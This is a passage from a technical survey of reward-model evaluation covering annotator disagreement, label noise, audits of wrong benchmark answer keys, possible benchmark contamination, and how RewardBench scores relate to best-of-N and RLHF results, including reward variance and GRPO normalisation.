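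## How high accuracy can go, given disagreement and wrong labels

RM-Bench counts a reward model as wrong whenever its choice differs from the answer key, even if the key is wrong. A low score may therefore reflect incorrect labels as well as a preference for style.

Labels can limit accuracy in three ways that are easy to confuse. If people disagree about which response is better, no model can match all of their labels. If the training labels contain errors, the reward model learns from worse examples, but it may still score well on a clean test. If a benchmark's answer key marks the wrong answer as correct, a perfect judge loses a point that a worse judge may get.

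### Where the 60–70% ceiling comes from

Lambert and colleagues based their accuracy ceiling of 60% to 70% for Anthropic's and OpenAI's older test sets on a paper by Wang and colleagues, which appears to be *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). That paper cites earlier findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time and that OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

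Both figures measure how often people agree, not how accurate a model can be, and the second is already above 70%. Reward models had also scored above 70% on this kind of data. Lin and colleagues' small Gemma-2B reward model, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, scored 70.4% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, well above the 63% agreement rate. Several models in the 2024 RewardBench table average between 71% and 75% on Prior Sets, but this is weaker evidence. Prior Sets gives four datasets equal weight, so a model that scored 70% on three of them and 100% on the fourth would average 77.5%.

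### Converting agreement into a ceiling

Suppose every pair has one truly better response, and each annotator picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators agree 70% of the time, $q$ is 0.82. A perfect reward model always picks the better response, so it matches a single annotator's label whenever that annotator is right, which is 82% of the time. The agreement rate is lower because a mistake by either annotator can cause a disagreement, while a perfect model disagrees with a label only when the annotator who gave it is wrong.

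The same formula gives a ceiling of 84% for OpenAI's 72.6%. Anthropic's 63% is harder to convert because it compares two different groups, researchers and crowd workers. If both groups were equally accurate, the ceiling would be 75%. If the researchers were always right, every disagreement would be a crowd worker's mistake, and a perfect model would score 63% against the crowd workers' labels. The HH-RLHF result makes the second case unlikely, unless the reward model learned to predict the crowd workers' mistakes.

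It could have done so, because annotators often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a confident tone misleads every annotator into choosing the worse response, and that annotators make independent mistakes on the rest. If two annotators agree on 70% of all pairs, a perfect judge would match one annotator's labels only 71% of the time. A reward model that had learned to favour the confident tone on those misleading pairs, and was otherwise perfect, would be a worse judge but would score 81%.

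A tester can raise the ceiling on accuracy by collecting several labels per pair and using the majority label. If annotators are each right 82% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 91% of the time with three annotators and 96% with five. Extra labels don't correct mistakes that all the annotators make.

### When no single answer is right

Two people can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong. One may want a two-line explanation of compound interest and the other a worked example. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking can do no better than predict the more popular choice.

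If a share $m$ of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, a model can match a randomly chosen person's label with probability $m$ at most. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which is never larger than $m$. Averaging over all the pairs in a test gives

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If people agree 70% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 70% and 82%. The limit is 82% if every pair is equally contested. It falls to 70% if people agree completely on 40% of pairs and split evenly on the other 60%, because a model can do no better than chance on the split pairs.

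Collecting more labels helps to show whether people disagree because they make independent mistakes or because they want different things. With independent mistakes, a clear majority emerges on nearly every pair as votes accumulate, but if people want different things, some pairs stay close to an even split however many people vote. A tester can then drop those pairs or report them separately, instead of treating a narrow majority as the truth.

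*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreement in preference data often reflects people's individual perspectives rather than noise. When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model should ideally give both nearly equal scores. The Bradley–Terry loss favours this if the training data contains several labels for the pair, because the loss for evenly split labels is lowest when the scores are equal. But the paper reports that standard reward models still score one response clearly higher, which in RLHF would push the policy towards one group's preferences.

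Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model is overconfident on pairs that annotators disagree about. If annotators split evenly on a pair, a model that scores the two responses 0.01 apart is as likely to match the label as one that scores them 5 apart. To detect overconfidence, a tester has to compare the model's predicted probabilities with the actual share of votes.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

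A reward model that accounted for each user's taste could score above the ceiling for a mixed group, but only if each person's answers are stable. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated identical or similar material more than once. They used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is.

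Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In 44 of the PRISM cases, both ratings were of exactly the same prompt and response, and they differed by an average of 35 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

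Inconsistent ratings of similar prompts are not always errors, because the prompts can differ in how harmful they are. The team therefore chose three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to instructions for overriding a reactor's safety controls and zero to an equivalent request in different technical language.

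The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so averaging over more people wouldn't cancel out the inconsistency. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large group of annotators would probably have caused some of those changes, because close votes flip easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

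This evidence applies only partly to reasoning tasks. People have far more to base a judgement on when choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution than when choosing a number from 0 to 100 for a greeting. The paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The results matter more for the chat and safety parts of a benchmark, and for pairs of correct solutions where the annotator has to decide which explanation is clearer.

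The earlier formula also applies to one person's repeated choices. If someone makes the same choice 80% of the time when shown the same pair again, the maximum accuracy on their labels is between 80% and 89%, even for a model built for that person.

### Errors in the training labels

With enough data, a reward model could learn from randomly mislabelled pairs and still order every pair in a clean test correctly, so noise in training labels doesn't limit accuracy the way noise in test labels does. Suppose labellers swap the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of training pairs, at random. The better response still wins 80% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model scores that response log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher than the other. The swaps shrink the gap but leave the order unchanged. They destroy all the information about which response is better only when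 their rate reaches 50%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its training set, HelpSteer2, records how strongly an annotator preferred one response over another, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The team replaced some of these labels with random values from the scale, trained the model, and tested it on the unchanged benchmarks. Accuracy is in percent.

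| Training labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | RewardBench Reasoning | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 80.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 72.2 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 72.4 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 66.8 | 45.2 |

With half the labels replaced by random values, the average on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, so the reward model kept about three quarters of its lead over guessing. Replacing half the labels makes fewer than half of them wrong, because a random value has a three-in-seven chance of favouring the same response as the original label. If the original labels all favoured the better response, about 71% still did so after the replacement, 21% favoured the worse one and 7% became ties.

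The Reasoning scores are too erratic to show how label noise affects reasoning. The model did better with 75% of the labels replaced than with 50%, and it scored 66.8% when all of them were random. An accidental preference for one of the surface cues in RewardBench's mathematics pairs could raise or lower the score a lot. All the results come from one base model, one training set and one training method, which was designed for graded labels instead of the usual chosen-or-rejected ones.

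In a second test, the team moved labels up or down by one step on the scale. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average was 84.6%. The paper calls this systematic noise, but no label switches from favouring one response to favouring the other. For example, "slightly better" becomes "about equal" or "better". The result therefore doesn't show that reward models stay accurate when trained on labels with consistent errors, such as those from annotators who always prefer the longer solution. More data with the same error would only strengthen that preference in the model.

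Estimates of label noise vary widely across real training sets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a Stanford dataset.

The two high figures are doubtful estimates of how many labels are wrong. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of them, yet Lin and colleagues' small reward model matched 70.4%. The figures may be too high partly because the paper treats each response separately, so a decent answer that lost to a better one could look mislabelled even though the preference was correct.

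The same paper shows that the training method affects how much wrong labels harm a reward model. The team flipped labels in the three cleaner training sets but not in the test sets, then trained small networks on an existing reward model's internal representations. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the network explained 64% of the variation in the test labels with ordinary training and 77% with the paper's method, SelectiveRM. On HelpSteer, the figures were 9% and 31%.

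SelectiveRM leaves out the training examples whose labels fit worst with the scores that the model currently gives to similar examples. The developer chooses what share of examples to keep, and the best share was roughly the share of labels that were correct. For example, if 30% of labels are wrong, the best share to keep is about 70%.

This method relies on similar responses deserving similar scores, which is often untrue in reasoning. Two programs that differ by one character may have almost identical representations in the network even though only one works. The method might then discard correct labels that would help train the model to distinguish such programs. The paper tested the method on ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and safety, so its value for mathematics and code is unknown.

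### How an audit finds errors in answer keys

Even a benchmark that labels answers as correct or incorrect has a ceiling if some of those labels are wrong. For pairs, if a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and a judge is truly right with probability $t$, independently of those errors, its measured accuracy is

$$t(1-e) + (1-t)e.$$

With 5% of the keys wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect judge scores 95%.

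In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for such errors in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it relates each student's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. Here the "students" are 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them dedicated reward models, and a "correct" answer is one that matches the benchmark's key.

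Land and Bikel started with 20,986 items and removed 1,822 that couldn't help, mostly because every chat model had given the same answer. They estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model from items on which better models generally did better. Then they fitted a curve to each item, with four parameters:

$$P(\text{match the key}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability level at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and $a$ sets its steepness. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c$, and a very strong one with probability $d$. On an ordinary hard pair, weak models guess and strong ones get it right, so the curve rises from about 0.5 to 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models should reject it most often, so the curve falls.

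To detect this, the audit fits each item twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and compares how well the two curves fit the models' answers. Suppose the weakest third of models match the key 60% of the time, the middle third 40% and the strongest third 10%. A falling curve can follow this pattern, but the best-fitting rising curve is a flat line at 37%. The falling curve's average log-likelihood is about 0.10 higher. The audit flags every item for which this difference is above zero, including this one, and ranks the flagged items by the size of the difference.

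The audit flagged 874 items, about 5% of the total. To check the audit, GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments on both sides of an item and decided whether its key was correct, wrong or a matter of opinion. Excluding matters of opinion, it judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items. It judged the key wrong or a matter of opinion for 81% of all flagged items, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If those rates are right, the audit found about 710 such items and missed about 550.

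These checks are not fully independent, because the audit flags items on which strong models reject the key, and the judge that confirms the errors, GPT-5.4, is itself a strong model. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but the others may make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel also read the highest-ranked items, except those in GPQA Diamond, whose science questions were too specialised for them to judge. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes judged a key correct when the item was a matter of opinion.

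GPQA Diamond shows how the method can fail. Experts wrote and checked its answers, so few of its keys should be wrong, yet the audit flagged 6 of its 165 items. The likely cause is a tempting wrong option. Weak models guess among the four choices and are sometimes right, while stronger ones accept the same plausible argument for a wrong answer. A falling curve can therefore come from an especially hard question with a correct key. This is a serious risk for tests of difficult reasoning, because deleting flagged items automatically could remove problems that current models get wrong for the same reason. A tester should have someone review the items before removing them.

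Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key is simpler and works almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The full method still works with fewer models, though less well. With 57 models, 97% of its top 100 items were wrong, compared with 85% with 15 models. A team that has already tested a few dozen models on its own benchmark can run either check without generating new answers.

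### Why the labels are wrong

The share of flagged items varies greatly between benchmarks and between their parts:

| Part of benchmark | Items in the audit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 349 | 112 (32%) |
| RM-Bench code, hard | 576 | 69 (12%) |
| RM-Bench mathematics, hard | 1,385 | 35 (3%) |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 112 | 23 (21%) |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 380 | 37 (10%) |
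| RewardBench 2 Focus | 406 | 42 (10%) |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 147 | 13 (9%) |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 1,120 | 4 (under 1%) |

The most common cause of wrong labels is a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better. In RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, the shortened answer labeled correct is sometimes useless. For a request to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common, the answer labeled correct is one sentence that restates the task and contains no code, while the answer labeled wrong is a working program. A reward model that prefers the program is marked wrong, and the error is counted as style bias.

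If all 112 flagged keys in that group were wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 68% on it. So RM-Bench exaggerates style bias in chat. In mathematics it can't exaggerate the bias by much, because the audit flagged only 3% of the hard comparisons. Wrong keys can't explain why Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 28% there.

Precise IF has a similar problem, because a response can satisfy a constraint while answering the request badly. If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 79%. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 81.9%, so either some of the flagged labels are right, or a method that works through explicit criteria can match wrong labels by applying the constraint as literally as the benchmark does.

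Other errors come from the datasets a benchmark reuses. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct distance is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 metres as correct, and JudgeBench copied that answer key. Neither answer in the JudgeBench pair is right, so a judge that solves the problem has no basis for preferring the one labelled as better.

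Program tests miss errors too. In one RewardBench item, a function has to average the integers from one number through another and round the result to the nearest integer. The version labeled correct always rounds down, so it returns 1 for the numbers 1 and 2, whose average is 1.5. The version labeled buggy returns 2.

Some items have no single best answer. In one pair of Rust programs from RM-Bench, the functions are identical and only the surrounding explanation differs. In a JudgeBench question about how viruses most commonly kill cells, two of the ten options are defensible. Such pairs do little harm in a large training set because they average out, but in a test each one adds a point that depends on luck.

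### Reward models that agree with the mistakes

Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's items or labels. A model that has memorised the wrong labels will reproduce them, whereas a good judge should reject most of them.

On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched 78% of the keys that the audit identified as wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models. The Skywork model leads the published table of RewardBench 2, which Land co-authored. Land and Bikel found no similar pattern among the reward models on multiple-choice questions about facts and mathematics, so the effect seems specific to preference tests.

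The audit offers two explanations. The first is accidental contamination. The Skywork model's training set contains 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. The second is over-optimisation for the benchmarks. Developers may generate training data that resembles public tests, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on them, without training on the test items. It is unclear from the audit which explanation is right, because Skywork released the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for V2.

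A reward model might also agree with wrong labels without having seen the benchmark, if it learned the same rule that produced them, such as preferring any response that technically satisfies a constraint. Its score would still be a poor guide to its judgement elsewhere.

The effect could be large enough to change the ranking. The audit flagged an average of 11% of items in the five RewardBench 2 domains it covers. If the 40-point difference in agreement held for all of those items, it would add about 4 points to the Skywork model's overall score compared with its peers, which is more than the model's 2-point lead over second place in the 2025 table. This is a rough estimate, because the 78% and 38% come from the more strongly flagged items across all the preference benchmarks.

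Reward models in general also did better on preference tests than their overall ability would predict, and worse on multiple-choice mathematics. The differences were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of the models' abilities. They could reflect what the models are trained to do, so they aren't evidence of contamination. But they mean that a high score on a preference benchmark tends to overstate how well a reward model will recognise a correct answer in another format.

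New items could help separate the explanations. A tester would write new prompts, build pairs using the benchmark's rules, and have people identify the pairs that those rules label wrongly. Having memorised the old answer keys would not help a model match these new wrong labels, but a model that had learned the benchmark's labelling rule, whether from similar training data or by coincidence, would still match them.

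## What a benchmark score predicts about downstream results

Developers mostly use benchmark scores to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling or for RLHF. The scores are a fairly good guide for best-of-N sampling but a much worse one for RLHF, where the choice of policy and the gaps between scores also affect the result.

### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. They had a single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests. This Ai2 model has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For each prompt, the team graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The tests cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), Python programming (HumanEval+), mixed reasoning (Big-Bench Hard), facts (PopQA), checkable instructions (IFEval) and chat (AlpacaEval 2).

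The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Of the six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the test results, probably because spotting invented claims helps with many kinds of task. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Focus and Ties scores predicted results less well because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other tests.

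A correlation of 0.87 can be high largely because the sample includes very bad reward models, which almost any test can distinguish from decent ones. The paper lists RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N averages for 17 reward models that the team also used in RLHF. The correlation is 0.91 across all 17, but 0.65 without the three that the team made bad on purpose, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The ranking can still mislead among the remaining 14, where one model scored 67.1 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 50.0 on the best-of-N tests, while another scored only 60.0 but averaged 53.6.

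The choice of policy also limits what the result shows. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were right that the reward model's choice among them mattered less. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating with one another, so the team used the weaker policy. That makes sense for comparing reward models, but it doesn't show whether RewardBench 2 predicts which reward model will help a strong policy on problems it rarely solves. A developer can test this by taking a few hundred such problems with known answers, sampling from the policy, and comparing the reward models' picks.

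### Seventeen RLHF runs

Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO on the same prompts, once with each of the 17 reward models, and measured its average score on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and the DPO version averages 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with the Tulu preference mix in their training data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
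| Built on Tulu, bad on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with only the Skywork mix | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO averages come from different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

Among the nine reward models in the top row, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policy. The reward models' scores span nearly 19 points, but the policies finished within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Most of the policies matched the DPO version or came close to it.

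The benchmark did identify reward models that were too poor to use. The worst of them cut the policy's average to 38.0. Another scored 22.1 on the benchmark, close to guessing, and left the policy's average almost unchanged.

The three reward models built on Llama have the highest RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results of all 17, yet the policy gained at most 2.3 points from them. Across the 17 runs, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.72 with the PPO results. Without the three bad reward models, the correlation is −0.72. It is negative because five of the remaining 14 reward models have high scores but match the policy poorly, not because a better score does harm.

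### When the reward model doesn't match the policy

Differences in training data don't explain the Llama-based models' poor results. One of them was trained on the Tulu mix alone, with the same learning rate and number of passes as two Tulu-based reward models. It scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it reached 56.4. The Tulu-based models scored lower on RewardBench 2, at 60.0 and 58.9, but the policies trained with them reached 59.5 and 60.3.

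Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. They tested only a mild mismatch, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models all descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. They left out more distant families such as Qwen, whose different tokenizers would have complicated the training code. Reward models from those families might do even worse.

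It is unclear why the Llama-based models lagged. They score Llama's own answers slightly higher, which may lead them to reward wording that doesn't suit a Tulu policy. The scale of the scores could also matter, because a reward model with small gaps between its scores has less influence against a fixed KL penalty. The Llama-based models still lagged when the team lowered the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.0325, but the team tried no other values.

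The two reward models trained only on the Skywork mix did less harm. Malik and colleagues attribute these models' weaker results to the prompts, since the policy was trained on prompts from the Tulu mix. But the Tulu mix also contains answers written by the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so reward models trained on that mix learned from the policy's responses as well as its prompts. The runs therefore don't separate the effects of prompt shift from those of response shift.

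For RLHF, the RewardBench 2 paper advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) to their own model instead of downloading the weights. Two of the Llama-based reward models were trained on both preference mixes and brought the policy to scores of 54.5 and 55.8. The same recipe applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT produced a reward model that scored about 4 points lower on RewardBench 2 but brought the policy to 60.4. The Llama-based models' results show that downloaded weights are a reasonable choice for best-of-N sampling.

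### Other benchmarks and RLHF

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

Frick and colleagues compared scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) with the results of RLHF training. Malik and colleagues' 17 runs provide an independent check, and they show that PPE has the same problem. The Llama-based reward models have the three highest scores on its correctness half, 63.7% to 64.6%. On the human-preference half they scored 63.2% to 63.5%, level with the best of the well-matched reward models, so a developer could not have told the two groups apart. The runs are only a partial check of the human-preference half, because they measured the policy on standard tests and not by human votes. The Llama-based models also scored highest on RM-Bench and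 the first RewardBench.

### How identical rankings can train at different speeds

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy is not enough. Policy-gradient methods, the group that includes PPO, make an answer likelier when its score is above the policy's average for that prompt. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, and ignoring the KL penalty, each step changes the number for answer $y$ in proportion to

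$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. An answer's influence therefore depends on how often the policy gives it as well as on its score.

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a geometry problem: a wrong answer 50% of the time, a partly right one 49.9% of the time, and a complete solution 0.1% of the time. Two reward models rank the three answers correctly. The "spread" model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and the "flat" model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1.

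| Answer | Probability | Spread score | Change | Flat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | −0.1253 | 0 | −0.0030 |
| Partly right | 49.9% | 0.5 | +0.1245 | 0.01 | +0.0020 |
| Complete | 0.1% | 1 | +0.0007 | 1 | +0.0010 |

Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%, but the one with spread-out scores moves the policy towards partly right answers about 60 times faster. The one with flat scores clearly separates the complete solution from the rest, which hardly helps because the policy almost never writes that solution.

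Razin and colleagues summarise the separation as the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance is 0.063 for the spread reward model and 0.001 for the flat one. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

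The variance depends on the policy's probabilities, so the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. If a different policy gave the complete solution half the time, the flat reward model would train it quickly. A benchmark that tests only the reward model cannot measure this variance.

### Testing the effect of reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models. Five of these were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and other models' answers. To make a flat reward model, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which doesn't change the ranking of answers to any prompt.

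| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Flat, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The flat reward model improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on ArmoRM's own scores also worked less well than training on one of its imperfect substitutes. The way the team scaled the scores helps explain this. They gave every reward model the same overall spread across prompts and answers, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of that spread between answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of ArmoRM's spread lies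 between prompts, and differences between prompts don't train the policy to favour one answer over another. The link between variance and progress persisted when the team instead equalised the average variance within prompts.

Variance is a less reliable predictor than the main experiment suggests. In that experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. But these correlations rest on only six reward models, including the artificial flat one, which combines perfect accuracy with slow training. Three repeats used a smaller policy, a differently prepared policy or a different standard of quality, and the correlation for variance in these was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better in all four experiments, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94.

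The table also suggests that benchmarks that use other models' answers can mislead. Of the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training the policy, which tended to exploit their errors.

In another experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that improved true quality most differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model favors, and RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in its own rewards, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

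### Whether normalising within a group removes the effect

GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores with one another. With the formula in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), answer $k$ has an advantage of

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The policy shifts towards answers with positive advantages.

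In a group of eight answers to the geometry problem, four are wrong and four are partly right. The spread reward model scores the wrong answers 0 and the partly right ones 0.5, so $s$ is 0.25. The flat model scores them 0 and 0.01, so $s$ is 0.005. Both models give advantages of almost exactly −1 and +1, so the 60-fold difference in speed disappears.

The effect returns if the scores are close enough. With a gap of 0.0001 and an $\varepsilon$ of the same size, the advantages shrink to a third. If all the scores in a group are identical, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

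The two reward models also differ whenever a group includes a complete solution. In a group with four wrong answers, three partly right ones and one complete solution, the spread reward model gives the partly right answers an advantage of +0.54, while the flat one gives them −0.36. Dividing by $s$ sets the overall scale but doesn't change the relative gaps.

A bigger problem is that the division magnifies errors as well as real differences. Suppose changes in wording shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The spread reward model would still score partly right answers above wrong ones almost every time, but the flat one would do so only 64% of the time. GRPO would then turn many of the flat model's misordered pairs into full-sized updates in the wrong direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, if nothing else changes, the minimum error in GRPO's updates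 is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Normalisation therefore makes training noisy instead of slow, unless the reward model separates close answers very precisely.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether to keep the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the scores came from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were noise-free. In *GDPO* (2026), which trained small Qwen models to call software tools, dropping it reduced the share of outputs in the required format, one of the two things rewarded, from 76% to 0%. Average accuracy barely changed.

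Razin and colleagues used GRPO only when comparing different policies, so their experiments don't settle the matter for GRPO. They tested the flat reward model with RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the spread of their scores. They also tried multiplying all the scores by a constant, which didn't change the pattern in early tests, and they warn that this also amplifies noise. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the scores to raise their variance before GRPO uses them. GRPO divides by the spread, which cancels nearly all the effect of multiplying by a constant, so an adjustment has to change the relative gaps between scores.

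### Ranking errors that harm training and errors that help

Accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out how different errors affect policy-gradient training:

| Error in the scores | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to give the bad answer |
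| A bad answer that the policy often gives gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer has the wrong score, but one still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

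The last case follows from the formula for the size of each change. A mediocre answer that the policy gives often can gain probability faster than an excellent one that it gives rarely, even though the excellent one scores higher. In a simulation, the best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and then stalled for a long time. When the team introduced an error by scoring the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer. The error saved more time when the best answer was rarer at the start.

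In the geometry example, the reward model with more spread-out scores gives faster early progress, but its policy could get stuck on partly right answers. The theory covers only a single prompt and a very simple policy with exact gradients, and it assumes that raising one answer's probability doesn't also raise that of similar answers. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning to give the mediocre ones may also make the best ones more likely.

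Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two checkable constraints, and gave either half a point for each constraint met or one point only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some cases, though, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the difference in difficulty isn't enough to tell which reward will work better.

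### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how a benchmark counts errors. Besides the items that ordinary accuracy counts as correct, their harm-aware accuracy accepts any item on which every rejected response scores below the average of the policy's own answers to that prompt:

$$\max_k\, r(x, y^-_k) \;<\; \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x) \,\big\},$$

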